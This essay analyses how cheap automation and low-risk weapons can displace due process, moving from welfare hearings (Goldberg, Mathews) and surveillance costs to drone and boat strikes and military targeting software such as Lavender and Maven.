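# How cheap automation displaces due process in government

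## What due process costs and how automation changes the price

Due process is the set of steps a government owes a person before or after it acts against them: notice, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker, reasons and review. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the U.S. Constitution forbid the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Lawyers in Britain and Australia call much the same thing natural justice or procedural fairness. Each step requires somebody to look at one person's case. A decision on the facts of that case is called an individual determination, as opposed to a rule or match that an agency applies to a whole list of names.

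Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to supply the finding on which an official acts. It often lets governments act faster than they could through due process. Agencies have used it to raise welfare debts, accuse people of fraud, advise judges on bail and end the legal status of foreign students, and armed forces have used software to draw up lists of targets. Critics argue that automation displaces due process because it is so cheap, and a standard example is Robodebt, Australia's scheme of automated welfare debts. Knowing what due process costs helps in assessing that argument.

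### What a hearing contains and why it is slow

The fullest American list of the steps comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The plaintiffs were New York City residents on welfare whose payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. When they sued, no rule required notice or a hearing before a cutoff. The state and the city then adopted a procedure, which the plaintiffs challenged as inadequate. Under it, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and then convince a supervisor, who sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the case, and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

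The justices held that this fell short, mainly because the recipient never got to speak to the person who decided. Before the money stopped, they required:

- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to present evidence orally and to question hostile witnesses;
- a lawyer, if the recipient wanted one and could find one;
- an impartial decision-maker who had taken no part in the original decision;
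- a decision that rests only on the law and the evidence at the hearing;
- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

Nearly every part of due process takes somebody's working time, and very little of that time serves more than one case, because each notice has to describe the recipient's own facts and an official has to listen to each recipient. Due process also adds delay, since notice is worthless unless the person has some days to act on it.

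The city defended its practice on grounds of cost. It argued that stopping payments promptly protects public money, and that holding hearings only after termination, and only for people who object, avoids a great many hearings because most people don't object. The majority conceded that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings. But they answered that quick hearings and better use of staff could limit the expense, and that a person who loses welfare by mistake has nothing to live on during the dispute. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, noted that more than nine million Americans were on relief and objected that the government would now have to keep paying money it did not owe.

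Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made expense part of the test itself. Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. He had filled in a questionnaire, received the agency's tentative reasons and replied in writing before his benefits ended, but he had not had a hearing. To decide what process the government owes, the justices said, a court should weigh three factors:

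- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra safeguard would take.

The justices did not express the *Mathews* test as arithmetic, but it implies that a safeguard is due when the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the harm an error causes, exceeds the safeguard's cost. Eldridge lost, partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, and partly because his dispute concerned medical reports, which an official can judge on paper. The justices had widely varying estimates of what hearings would cost and chose none, saying only that the added cost "would not be insubstantial". They also observed that money spent on protecting undeserving claimants may come at the expense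 of deserving ones. Cost is always a factor under *Mathews*, but it does not decide the question alone.

Eldridge's case is good evidence that slow procedure hurts people. A claimant who asked for a hearing waited ten to eleven months for the decision, and because a reconsideration had to come first, more than a year passed between the cutoff and the final answer. Justice William Brennan wrote in his dissent that, in the meantime, Eldridge had reportedly lost his house to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed. Hearings were also slow in New York, where regulations promised a hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but a footnote in *Goldberg* records a concession at oral argument that the state did not keep to those limits.

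Access was also unequal, because hearings go to people who ask for them. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Goldberg* quoted two welfare scholars who thought that few poor people had the security and tenacity to pursue an appeal. The parties in *Mathews* disputed the reversal rate, with figures ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed. The justices distrusted both figures, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. Neither rate measures how many mistakes stood because nobody appealed. Software that cleared the queue would help the people waiting in it, and a fair comparison would be between an automated system and the hearings people actually got, including the late ones.

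### Protection that nobody wrote down

Expense, as well as rules about hearings, has helped shield people from government agencies. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden called this kind of protection a latent structural constraint, meaning one that exists only because an intrusion is expensive or difficult. Nobody designs a latent constraint, unlike an explicit one such as a fence, which somebody builds to keep people out.

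Surden gives court files as an example. Trial records often contain social security numbers and bank details, and the records were public. But finding those details meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for boxes of paper and reading through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did. When courts put searchable documents on the web, people lost a protection that had worked like a right, even though it had never been written into law. Surden calls such a change a "rights-shift".

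These losses tend to be abrupt. A speeding fine deters some drivers more than others, and those who break the limit do so by varying amounts. A device that keeps a car from going above 100 miles an hour restrains every driver until it fails, and then it restrains no one. Surden thinks high costs behave like the device. He would have lawmakers ask which cost a new technology lowers, what unwanted conduct that cost was preventing, and what else could restrain the conduct while leaving other uses of the technology free. High costs also block harmless and useful conduct, he concedes, so restoring the whole barrier would usually be a mistake.

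He was writing about privacy, but the idea applies fairly easily to caseworkers. An agency with a few hundred investigators could pursue only so many people, whatever the statute allowed, so it had a reason to start with the strongest cases. That limit came from staffing rather than law, so software can remove it without any change to the statute.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated how far the price of following a suspect can fall. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani made their own estimates, putting an agent of the Federal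 Bureau of Investigation (FBI) at $50 an hour, including benefits, and adding fuel, service fees and installation time.

| Method | Cost per hour, 1 day | Cost per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit on foot, five agents | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Radio beeper, one car with two agents | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
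| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Labour accounts for almost all of the difference in cost. The beeper still needs two agents in a car around the clock. The GPS device needs two agents for an hour to install it and another hour to remove it, and in between it needs only a $40 monthly subscription. The five cars cost 770 times as much as the device over 28 days and about 28 times as much over a single day. *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani's summary for a general audience, uses the one-day figure.

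Bankston and Soltani used these figures to derive a rule of thumb that if a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one cost, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Constitution should restrain it. The beeper cost well over a third as much as the cars, so it passes, while the GPS device fails by a wide margin. Both results fit how the Supreme Court treated the devices. Bankston and Soltani admit that ten is a somewhat arbitrary number. A more serious weakness is that they compare each technique only with the one just before it, so three successive fivefold cuts in cost would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without triggering the rule. Their estimates also leave out equipment and the time people spend studying the data. The second omission is the one that matters for due process, because hearings are mostly for studying the evidence.

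They note that the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use at the time of the *Jones* ruling. Following 3,000 targets with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the Bureau employed, even if every agent had worked around the clock.

### Whether courts restore the balance

Orin Kerr, a law professor, gives the optimistic reply in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and it requires police to get a warrant for many searches. Kerr argues that judges adjust its rules as technology changes. When a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to obtain, they tighten the rules, and when a new tool helps criminals, as the car did, they loosen them. He uses this to explain rules that seem unrelated. For example, police need a warrant to search a house but not a car,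 and to point a heat sensor at a home but not to photograph it from an aeroplane. He compares the judges to drivers who use the accelerator to hold a steady speed over hills.

On this view, the law eventually restores protection that falling costs take away, but this can take a long time. The Supreme Court left telephone calls unprotected against wiretaps in 1928 and did not reverse itself until 1967. Kerr concludes from the episode that courts should usually wait before they rule on a new technology, because legislatures are more likely to act while the courts stay silent and an early wrong ruling is hard to undo. He may well be right that waiting produces a better rule, but the people affected by the technology in the meantime go without protection.

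The newest test of the theory is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned geofence warrants. These order a company to hand over data on every phone that was near a crime scene and, eventually, to name some of the owners. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. On June 29, 2026, the justices held that police conduct a search when they obtain such data. They relied heavily on a 2018 decision about phone records, which had stressed how easily and cheaply police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements. The adjustment thus came ten years after the first warrant, when little was left for it to change. Google, the only company known to comply with geofence warrants, had moved the data onto users' own phones in July 2025 and told the justices that it could no longer answer the warrants.

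Kerr's theory may also not apply to welfare or immigration because he describes criminal cases, in which a defendant who faces prison has a lawyer with every incentive to attack the evidence. A person who receives a demand for a few hundred dollars usually has no lawyer and may find it easier to pay. Scholars and legislators have proposed ways to adapt due process to software, but a court can't adjust the rules until somebody brings a case.

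### What a cheap option does to an agency

A cheap option can change what an agency does in three ways: substitution, the volume effect and the burden shift. People often fail to distinguish them when they argue about automation.

Substitution means that officials use the cheap method on cases they would have handled anyway, so the number of people affected need not change. Crowding out occurs when the cheap method replaces a slower procedure that remains in the law.

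The volume effect is the rise in the number of actions when each one becomes cheaper. It multiplies errors even if the error rate stays the same. In an example with invented numbers, an agency has a budget of 1,000,000. A review by an official costs 50, so the budget covers 20,000 reviews. An automated review costs 1, so the same budget covers 1,000,000. If officials and software each get 2% of cases wrong, automation raises the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 20,000. To keep it at 400, the software would need an error rate of 0.04%, a fiftieth of the officials' rate. The agency does not know which 20,000 people received wrong decisions, and even if it did, giving each of them a review by an official would use up the entire budget a second time.

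Correct decisions also rise, from 19,600 to 980,000, and if those cases are real frauds or overpayments, that is a serious argument for the software. But the agency chooses whether to take on more cases. If it bought the software and stayed at 20,000 cases, it would spend 20,000 of its budget, make the same 400 mistakes and have 980,000 left for hearings.

The test in *Mathews* works poorly as the number of cases grows. The U.S. Supreme Court counted the total cost of the additional hearings but treated error as a rate across the general run of cases. In the stylised example, the error rate stays the same while the cost of individual review for everyone rises from 1 million to 50 million. An agency could therefore automate, act against fifty times as many people, and then argue with some force that it cannot afford to hear them. A judge could answer that the agency created the expense itself,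 but the three factors do not require that answer.

A burden shift is a change that requires the person accused to disprove a claim that the agency once had to prove. Part of the saving comes from moving work to that person. If each of the million people in the example spends the equivalent of 10 on finding old payslips and writing a reply, the public bears a cost of 10 million so that the agency can decide cases for 1 each. No agency records that cost in its accounts. Such burdens can also arise without software. The disability statute in Eldridge's case, which Congress wrote for a system of paper files, already required the worker to keep proving the disability. Strictly, that rule was a burden shift only if the agency had previously had to prove that the worker was not disabled.

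The effects can also occur separately. GPS trackers replaced agents in cars and let the FBI follow more people, but did not change the burden of proof at trial. Geofence requests grew more than tenfold in two years while each one still took the form of a warrant, so volume can grow even when the formal procedure remains.

Whether cheapness displaced due process in a particular case is a question of fact, and it breaks down into four smaller ones.

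1. What procedure existed before? Sometimes the honest answer is very little, or a right to a hearing that few people ever used.
2. What became cheap? It may have been the finding, the notice, the enforcement or the act itself, and a fall in the price of one does not make the others cheaper.
3. Did officials drop the procedure? They may have abolished it, left it on paper while cases went around it, or kept it and overloaded it.
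4. What other cause could explain the result? A government may want to save money, look tough or win a war, and it may have resolved to skip the hearing before anyone offered it software. If officials would have done the same with clerks and paper lists, the low price explains at most the scale.

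## Drone strikes in place of capture and trial

Since 2001 the United States has used armed drones to kill terrorism suspects abroad. People choose the targets, so the decisions are not automated, but drones have made them easier to carry out. Critics of the strikes argue much as critics of welfare software do, saying that officials gave up on capturing and trying suspects because killing them had become so easy.

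The U.S. government prosecuted one man over a 2009 bomb plot and killed another with a drone. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner carrying 289 passengers as it approached Detroit. FBI agents questioned him, prosecutors charged him in an ordinary federal court, and he pleaded guilty on October 12, 2011. He is serving a life sentence. He had told the agents that Anwar Al-Aulaqi, a U.S.-born cleric in Yemen, approved the attack. The government never publicly charged Al-Aulaqi with a crime, and it killed him in a drone strike on September 30, 2011, twelve days before Abdulmutallab's plea. *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on a suit by Al-Aulaqi's father, describes both cases.

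### What each route costs

To try a suspect, the government must first capture him, which means sending troops or persuading another government to arrest him. It then needs somewhere to hold and question him, and evidence it is willing to show a court. It can also hold him without trial as a wartime prisoner, as it has at Guantánamo Bay, its naval base in Cuba. A strike avoids all of these steps, but the government still has to find him. Al-Aulaqi's father alleged that officials had watched his son for weeks before they fired.

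| | Capture, detention and trial | Drone strike |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to U.S. troops | High if a raid has to enter hostile territory | Almost none |
| Political cost | A dispute over where to hold the prisoner | Little at home, but anger in the country where the missile lands |
| Legal exposure | Court review of the detention, and possibly a trial | Lawsuits by relatives, which judges have dismissed |
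| Intelligence | The prisoner may talk | The suspect's knowledge dies with him |

In a speech in May 2013, President Barack Obama said that his government preferred capture where it was feasible, but that it seldom was, because a raid would often endanger more people, American and civilian, than a strike. A commentary published after the speech by Stanford University's Hoover Institution agreed, and argued that targets who expected raids rather than missiles would prepare to make them as deadly for the soldiers as they could. However, the Pentagon reported that about 90% of its night raids ended without a shot, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings*. Most of those raids took place in Afghanistan, where the Americans had bases and tens of thousands of troops.

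In 2004 the Supreme Court let prisoners at Guantánamo file for habeas corpus, in which a judge reviews whether a detention is lawful, and in June 2008 it held that the Constitution guarantees them this right. The rulings added a legal burden to capturing suspects but not to killing them, since a dead suspect can't file a petition. Some critics on the left concluded that judges should review killings as well. Obama said in 2013 that the White House would consider special courts or independent boards to do this, but it never set one up.

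Defenders of the strikes reject the comparison with a trial because, in their view, the United States is at war with al-Qaeda under a statute that Congress passed in September 2001, and an army may kill enemy fighters without first offering them a chance to surrender. The Hoover Institution commentary took this position and held that the availability of prison cells was legally and morally irrelevant. If that is right, the suspects were never owed a trial and the drones displaced no due process, but if the war does not extend to a man in a car in Yemen, the strike is an execution without charge. Much of the disagreement over drones is about how far the war extends, which does not depend on their price.

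### Why strikes multiplied

In his first two years Obama authorised nearly four times as many strikes in Pakistan as George W. Bush had in eight. The New America Foundation, which counts from press reports, had recorded about 291 strikes under Obama by January 2013, and between 1,299 and 2,264 militant deaths. Estimates of civilian deaths vary much more. Some official Pakistani sources claimed 700 in 2009 alone, while American officials put the number from May 2008 to May 2010 at under thirty. A trial would have produced a finding about who each person was and what he had done. Without such findings, outsiders can't calculate an error rate or tell how many mistakes the extra strikes added.

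Low cost is the obvious explanation for the increase, but it fits the timing badly. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been firing missiles from drones in Pakistan since 2004, and the campaign expanded sharply only in July 2008. A growing fleet may account for some of the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations described drones and raids as a low-cost alternative to conventional forces that put fewer Americans in danger, and expected more of both for that reason. In Surden's terms, the danger to pilots and soldiers had been a latent structural constraint, because it limited how many people a president would try to kill in remote places, whatever the law allowed.

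Others blame the growing difficulty of holding prisoners. Obama had announced that he would close Guantánamo, and Congress had made it almost impossible to bring people captured abroad into the United States for detention or trial. The Hoover Institution commentary concluded that he had no politically acceptable place to put prisoners, and that his administration therefore appeared to prefer killing to capture. The one prominent capture of his first term, of Ahmed Warsame in 2011, supports this. The military held Warsame on a Navy ship in international waters and moved him to a federal court once a guilty plea was expected, an approach that would be impractical for dozens of prisoners.

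Here too, the dates fit the explanation only in part. The Supreme Court's habeas decision came a month before the strikes increased sharply, but Congress did not ban transfers from Guantánamo to the United States outright until January 2011, nearly two years into Obama's presidency. In 2018 President Donald Trump ordered that Guantánamo stay open, yet his first administration sent no new terrorism suspects there. This is evidence that Obama's reluctance to use the prison was not the main obstacle to capture. It does not rule out legal obstacles, because the courts and Congress still made detention awkward.

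In a third account, the expansion began under Bush, six months before Obama took office. This is correct, so Obama's detention policy can't have started it. But the account doesn't explain what did, or why Obama then authorised so many more strikes than Bush.

Comparing places would separate these accounts better than comparing dates. If drones displaced capture, captures should have fallen among suspects whom troops could reach, but if the difficulty was detention, captures should have held up wherever the Americans had a prison they could use. Capture missions by special operations forces more than tripled, from 675 raids in 2009 to about 2,200 in 2011, in the same years that drone strikes peaked. Most of these raids were in Afghanistan, where U.S. forces ran a large prison at Bagram. This is evidence against simple substitution and fits the detention account somewhat better, although Afghanistan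 also had the helicopters and soldiers that raids need. The best evidence would be the secret files on individual targets, which should show whether planners drew up a capture option and why they rejected it.

Most of the people whom drones killed in Pakistan's tribal areas would probably have stayed free otherwise, because the United States had no practical way to arrest them. That is the volume effect rather than crowding out. It is harder to tell whether the strike that killed al-Aulaqi replaced a capture. Yemen imprisoned him in 2006 and released him in December 2007. He then went into hiding, and U.S. forces tried to kill him at least once before they succeeded. Officials said that capturing him in 2011 was not feasible, but nobody outside the government has been able to check that claim.

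### Review inside the executive branch

Officials built a procedure for approving the strikes. In 2012 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that before approving a strike outside Afghanistan, they considered whether the target was a significant threat, what the strike would mean for another country's sovereignty, and how confident they were of the target's identity and of bystanders' safety. Proposed strikes on American citizens received an additional review. Attorney General Eric Holder said that the government could kill a citizen abroad only if he was a senior al-Qaeda leader who posed an imminent threat, his capture was not feasible and the operation complied with the laws of war. The administration told congressional oversight committees in February 2010 that it had approved lethal force against Al-Aulaqi, and by early 2013 the Senate Intelligence Committee had held 35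 meetings to question the programme.

Signature strikes were the furthest from judging each target individually. Operators do not know the names of the people they fire at. They choose a group because its behaviour, such as training with weapons or travelling in an armed convoy, matches a pattern that analysts associate with militants. A man carrying a rifle for another reason can also match that pattern. In 2011 U.S. diplomats warned that attacks on large groups of militants were harming relations with Pakistan. The CIA reportedly gave the State Department more influence over targets and agreed to pause strikes during Pakistani leaders' visits to the United States.

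The most detailed rules were the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), usually known as the Presidential Policy Guidance. They covered captures and killings outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities". The department that wanted to act nominated a target and made the first legal assessment. Other agencies then reviewed the nomination, which could go up to the president. Capture was the preferred option. As PBS reported when the text came out, lethal force required a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and "near certainty" that the target was present and that no noncombatant would be hurt. Obama released a redacted version only in August 2016, when a lawsuit seemed likely to force him to.

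Compared with the hearing in *Goldberg*, this procedure offered reasons and several rounds of review, but the suspect received no notice and had no chance to answer, and everyone who made the decision worked for the president. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, since a man who learns that he is on the list will hide, but an independent lawyer could still have argued his side in secret. The near-certainty standard was demanding, but it did more to protect bystanders and prevent mistaken identity than to test whether the allegations against the target were true.

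The guidance was also only presidential policy, so any later president could discard it without asking Congress. Trump replaced it with looser standards (White House, 2017), and President Joe Biden issued stricter ones in October 2022. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on January 30, 2025, and brought back his own rules. Those rules have governed such operations since then, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

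Weeks later his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave commanders more freedom to launch strikes and raids and let them target a wider range of people, as CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported. An official told the Air Force Times, in *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, that military leaders thought the White House's involvement had slowed their response to time-sensitive targets. This is good evidence that officials dropped a procedure because it was slow, but weak evidence about the drone's role in that decision, since drones had been just as fast under the stricter rules. Target-generating software speeds up an earlier step, the search for someone to strike.

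### Why no court ruled on Al-Aulaqi's killing

Nasser Al-Aulaqi sued in August 2010, after he heard that his son was on a military kill list. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, he asked the court to forbid the killing unless his son posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat and no means short of lethal force could stop him. Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December. He held that a father has no standing to assert the constitutional rights of an adult son, and that parts of the case were political questions, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. According to Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Bates would have had to determine how closely the son was tied to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and how closely that branch was tied to al-Qaeda itself. The government had also invoked its privilege to withhold state secrets, but Bates did not need to consider it. The father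 did not appeal.

In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*, the families of three Americans killed in drone strikes sought damages from the officials who had allegedly approved the strikes. The first strike killed Al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan, who was in the car with him. Two weeks later, another strike killed Al-Aulaqi's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, at an open-air café. That strike was aimed at someone else, whom it reportedly missed, and it killed at least seven people.

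In April 2014, Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed this case too, but on different grounds. She disagreed with Bates about the role of the courts, writing that the war powers give no one carte blanche "to deprive a U.S. citizen of his life without due process". The claims for Khan and the boy failed because officials had not targeted them, and carelessness does not violate the due process clause. She also rejected a Fourth Amendment claim, reasoning that a drone cannot seize anyone. But she found it plausible that the government had denied Anwar Al-Aulaqi due process. She did not decide whether it had, or whether he was entitled to a hearing.

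Collyer stopped there because she could find no remedy. No statute lets relatives sue federal officials for such a killing. The Supreme Court had allowed damages suits directly under the Constitution in *Bivens*, a 1971 case about federal narcotics agents, but had extended them to only two other situations, neither involving the military or national security. Collyer followed appeals courts that had refused such suits by Americans in military detention because, those courts held, the suits would draw judges into military decisions and take commanders away from their work.

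Her opinion cites *Mathews* and a related rule that, when officials have to act quickly, a remedy afterward may be enough. Al-Aulaqi had no remedy before or after his death, because his father had no standing while Al-Aulaqi was alive and the family had no right to damages once he was dead. Foreigners, who make up nearly all the people killed by drones, are in an even weaker position. When the owners of a Sudanese factory sued over its destruction by an American missile, an appeals court treated the whole matter as a political question.

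### Strikes on suspected drug boats

The boat strikes are a better test of the causal claim because an ordinary procedure clearly existed. The Coast Guard stopped suspected smugglers at sea, seized their cargo and handed the crews over for prosecution. *The Coast Guard Seizes. The Military Kills. Why?* (The Steady State and Eiland, 2026) describes this as a lawful alternative that is still available.

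In September 2025 the military began destroying such boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific instead. Its attack on November 30, 2026, was the 73rd it had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another followed on December 5. *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, puts the death toll at 248 or more. The military usually says that intelligence confirmed the smuggling and posts a video of the explosion. It offered no evidence that the boat it hit on December 5 was carrying drugs.

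The administration defends the campaign as war. Trump has said the country is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels, and the White House report bases the strikes on his powers as commander in chief and the right of self-defence against groups the government has designated as terrorist organisations. The report lists the 2001 statute as authority for strikes in Nigeria but not for those on the boats, so Congress has not authorised this campaign as it authorised the war on al-Qaeda.

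Democratic lawmakers and military legal scholars call the strikes extrajudicial killings. Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026) argue in *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* that the strikes extend military force into a law enforcement mission. Self-defence normally requires an armed attack, and calling smugglers terrorists does not make smuggling an armed attack. The strikes also seem poorly matched to their stated purpose, since fentanyl, the main cause of American overdose deaths, typically comes overland from Mexico. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived an attack have sued, as have relatives of two Trinidadians who died in another.

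The low risk to American forces has become part of the legal case for the strikes. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not approved. Justice Department lawyers argued that the strikes do not count as hostilities because the people on the boats can hardly endanger U.S. forces. Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) attacked this reasoning for treating the victims' harmlessness as a justification. Under the lawyers' argument, a safer weapon frees a president from a statutory limit as well as from practical ones.

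In one early attack, the military struck a damaged boat a second time and killed the survivors. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reports that the admiral in command consulted a military lawyer before giving the order. This was legal review of a kind, but the lawyer served in the command carrying out the attack.

Low cost explains little of the shift from capture to strikes. Armed drones had existed for more than twenty years, and their price did not fall suddenly before September 2025. The military still has to find and track each boat, as the Coast Guard does, so a strike avoids only the chase, boarding, custody and trial. Those steps also test whether the intelligence was right. If a boarding party finds no drugs, the crew can go home. A missile strike removes that check because it destroys the cargo and kills the people who could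 have explained it.

The pace of the campaign also suggests a political cause. CBS News' *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says* (2026) counted 70 strikes by October 4, and the military disclosed only three more in the following eight weeks, though strikes had not become more expensive. Smugglers may have changed their routes or stayed in port, but a government simply choosing the cheaper tool would have had no reason to set the older one aside for so long and then return to it. The change came in 2025, when the president classed smugglers as wartime enemies. The low risk to American forces made that decision easy to carry out and to repeat. Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could end the strikes through the annual defence bill.

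## Software that generates targets in Gaza and Iran

The Obama administration's procedures for drone strikes dealt with one suspect at a time. In a full-scale war, an army may attack a thousand places in a day, and nobody expects it to offer the people there a hearing. The laws of war instead require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Armies carry out these duties through target development, the process that turns a suspicion about a person or place into an approved target. This process is the closest thing to an individual determination that people under attack receive, though they have no part in it.

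### How an army checks a target

American practice runs through roughly five steps, and software shortens some of them much more than others.

| Step | What people do | What software shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | An analyst finds a person, building or vehicle with a possible military use and opens a file | The search, because programs scan images and signals and propose candidates |
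| Verification | Other analysts check that the evidence is correct and current, and compare the location with a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals | The gathering of evidence, and the comparison of old and new images if somebody asks for it |
| Legal review | A lawyer considers whether the laws of war allow the attack | The reading, through summaries |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would endanger | The matching of weapons to targets |
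| Approval | A commander weighs the expected harm against the military gain and decides | The handover of the file |

Automation saves the most work at the first step, finding possible targets. If a program finds them ten times faster, lawyers have ten times as many files to review, and each file gets less attention unless the army hires more lawyers.

Planners choose some targets well in advance and find others during the fighting. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the U.S. military handles targets chosen in advance. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel.

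Each step relies on the ones before it. A lawyer who opens a file marked "barracks" considers whether the army may bomb a barracks, and will probably trust that the building is one. NATO made a similar mistake without AI in 1999. CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav supply agency but no coordinates, so they worked out the location from three outdated maps and picked a building 440 metres away. It was the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved there. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database did not include it, and the reviewers missed the error because each of them relied on the previous validation. On the night of the strike, an analyst phoned headquarters with doubts but could not name a specific concern. The strike killed three journalists. *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker's essay on the Iran war in Artificial Bureaucracy, recounts the episode, drawing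 on the work of Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Much of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published two investigations in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) covers the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. *Lavender* (2024) covers the system of the same name, which recommends people as targets.

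Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told an interviewer that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day. That is more than a seven-hundredfold increase, although he said the army attacked only about half of the Gospel's targets.

For *Lavender*, Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, and had worked with the software. They said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using traits such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. In the first weeks of the war, it flagged as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.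 The army had approved the list for general use after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90% had links to Hamas.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly flagged some 3,700 people. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths, and it leaves out people who died beside a target. The officers told Abraham that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior one, and that a separate program alerted them when a man entered his family home. People set those limits on civilian deaths, and the limits would have been just as lethal with a list drawn up by hand.

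According to Abraham, the army in earlier wars marked only senior militants for killing in their homes, and officers had to build a case against each one. After October 7, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as such a target, whatever his rank. Officers could not build tens of thousands of cases by hand, so the army turned to Lavender. If his account is right, the army dropped the old standard first, and Lavender made that decision workable. Without the software, the army might have bombed fewer homes, or it might have bombed as many on thinner evidence.

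The Israeli military denies the central claim. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The military therefore accepts that the database exists but disputes how officers used it. Logs of how long officers spent on each name could settle this, but the public evidence consists of six anonymous accounts and the military's statement of its rules.

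### Maven and its productivity figures

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from drones. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, distinguishes the wider programme, which includes software that recognises objects in images, from the Smart System, the platform where staff use the results. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Every regional command now uses the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

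Operators used to carry data between eight or nine programs, but Maven puts it on one map. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection, which then moves through on-screen columns, one for each stage of the process. The system ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and an officer picks one. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude were added late to summarise documents, and Baker stresses that they do not detect targets. The remaining human role can be small. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once a person approves a target, the software can connect everything else from sensor to weapon.

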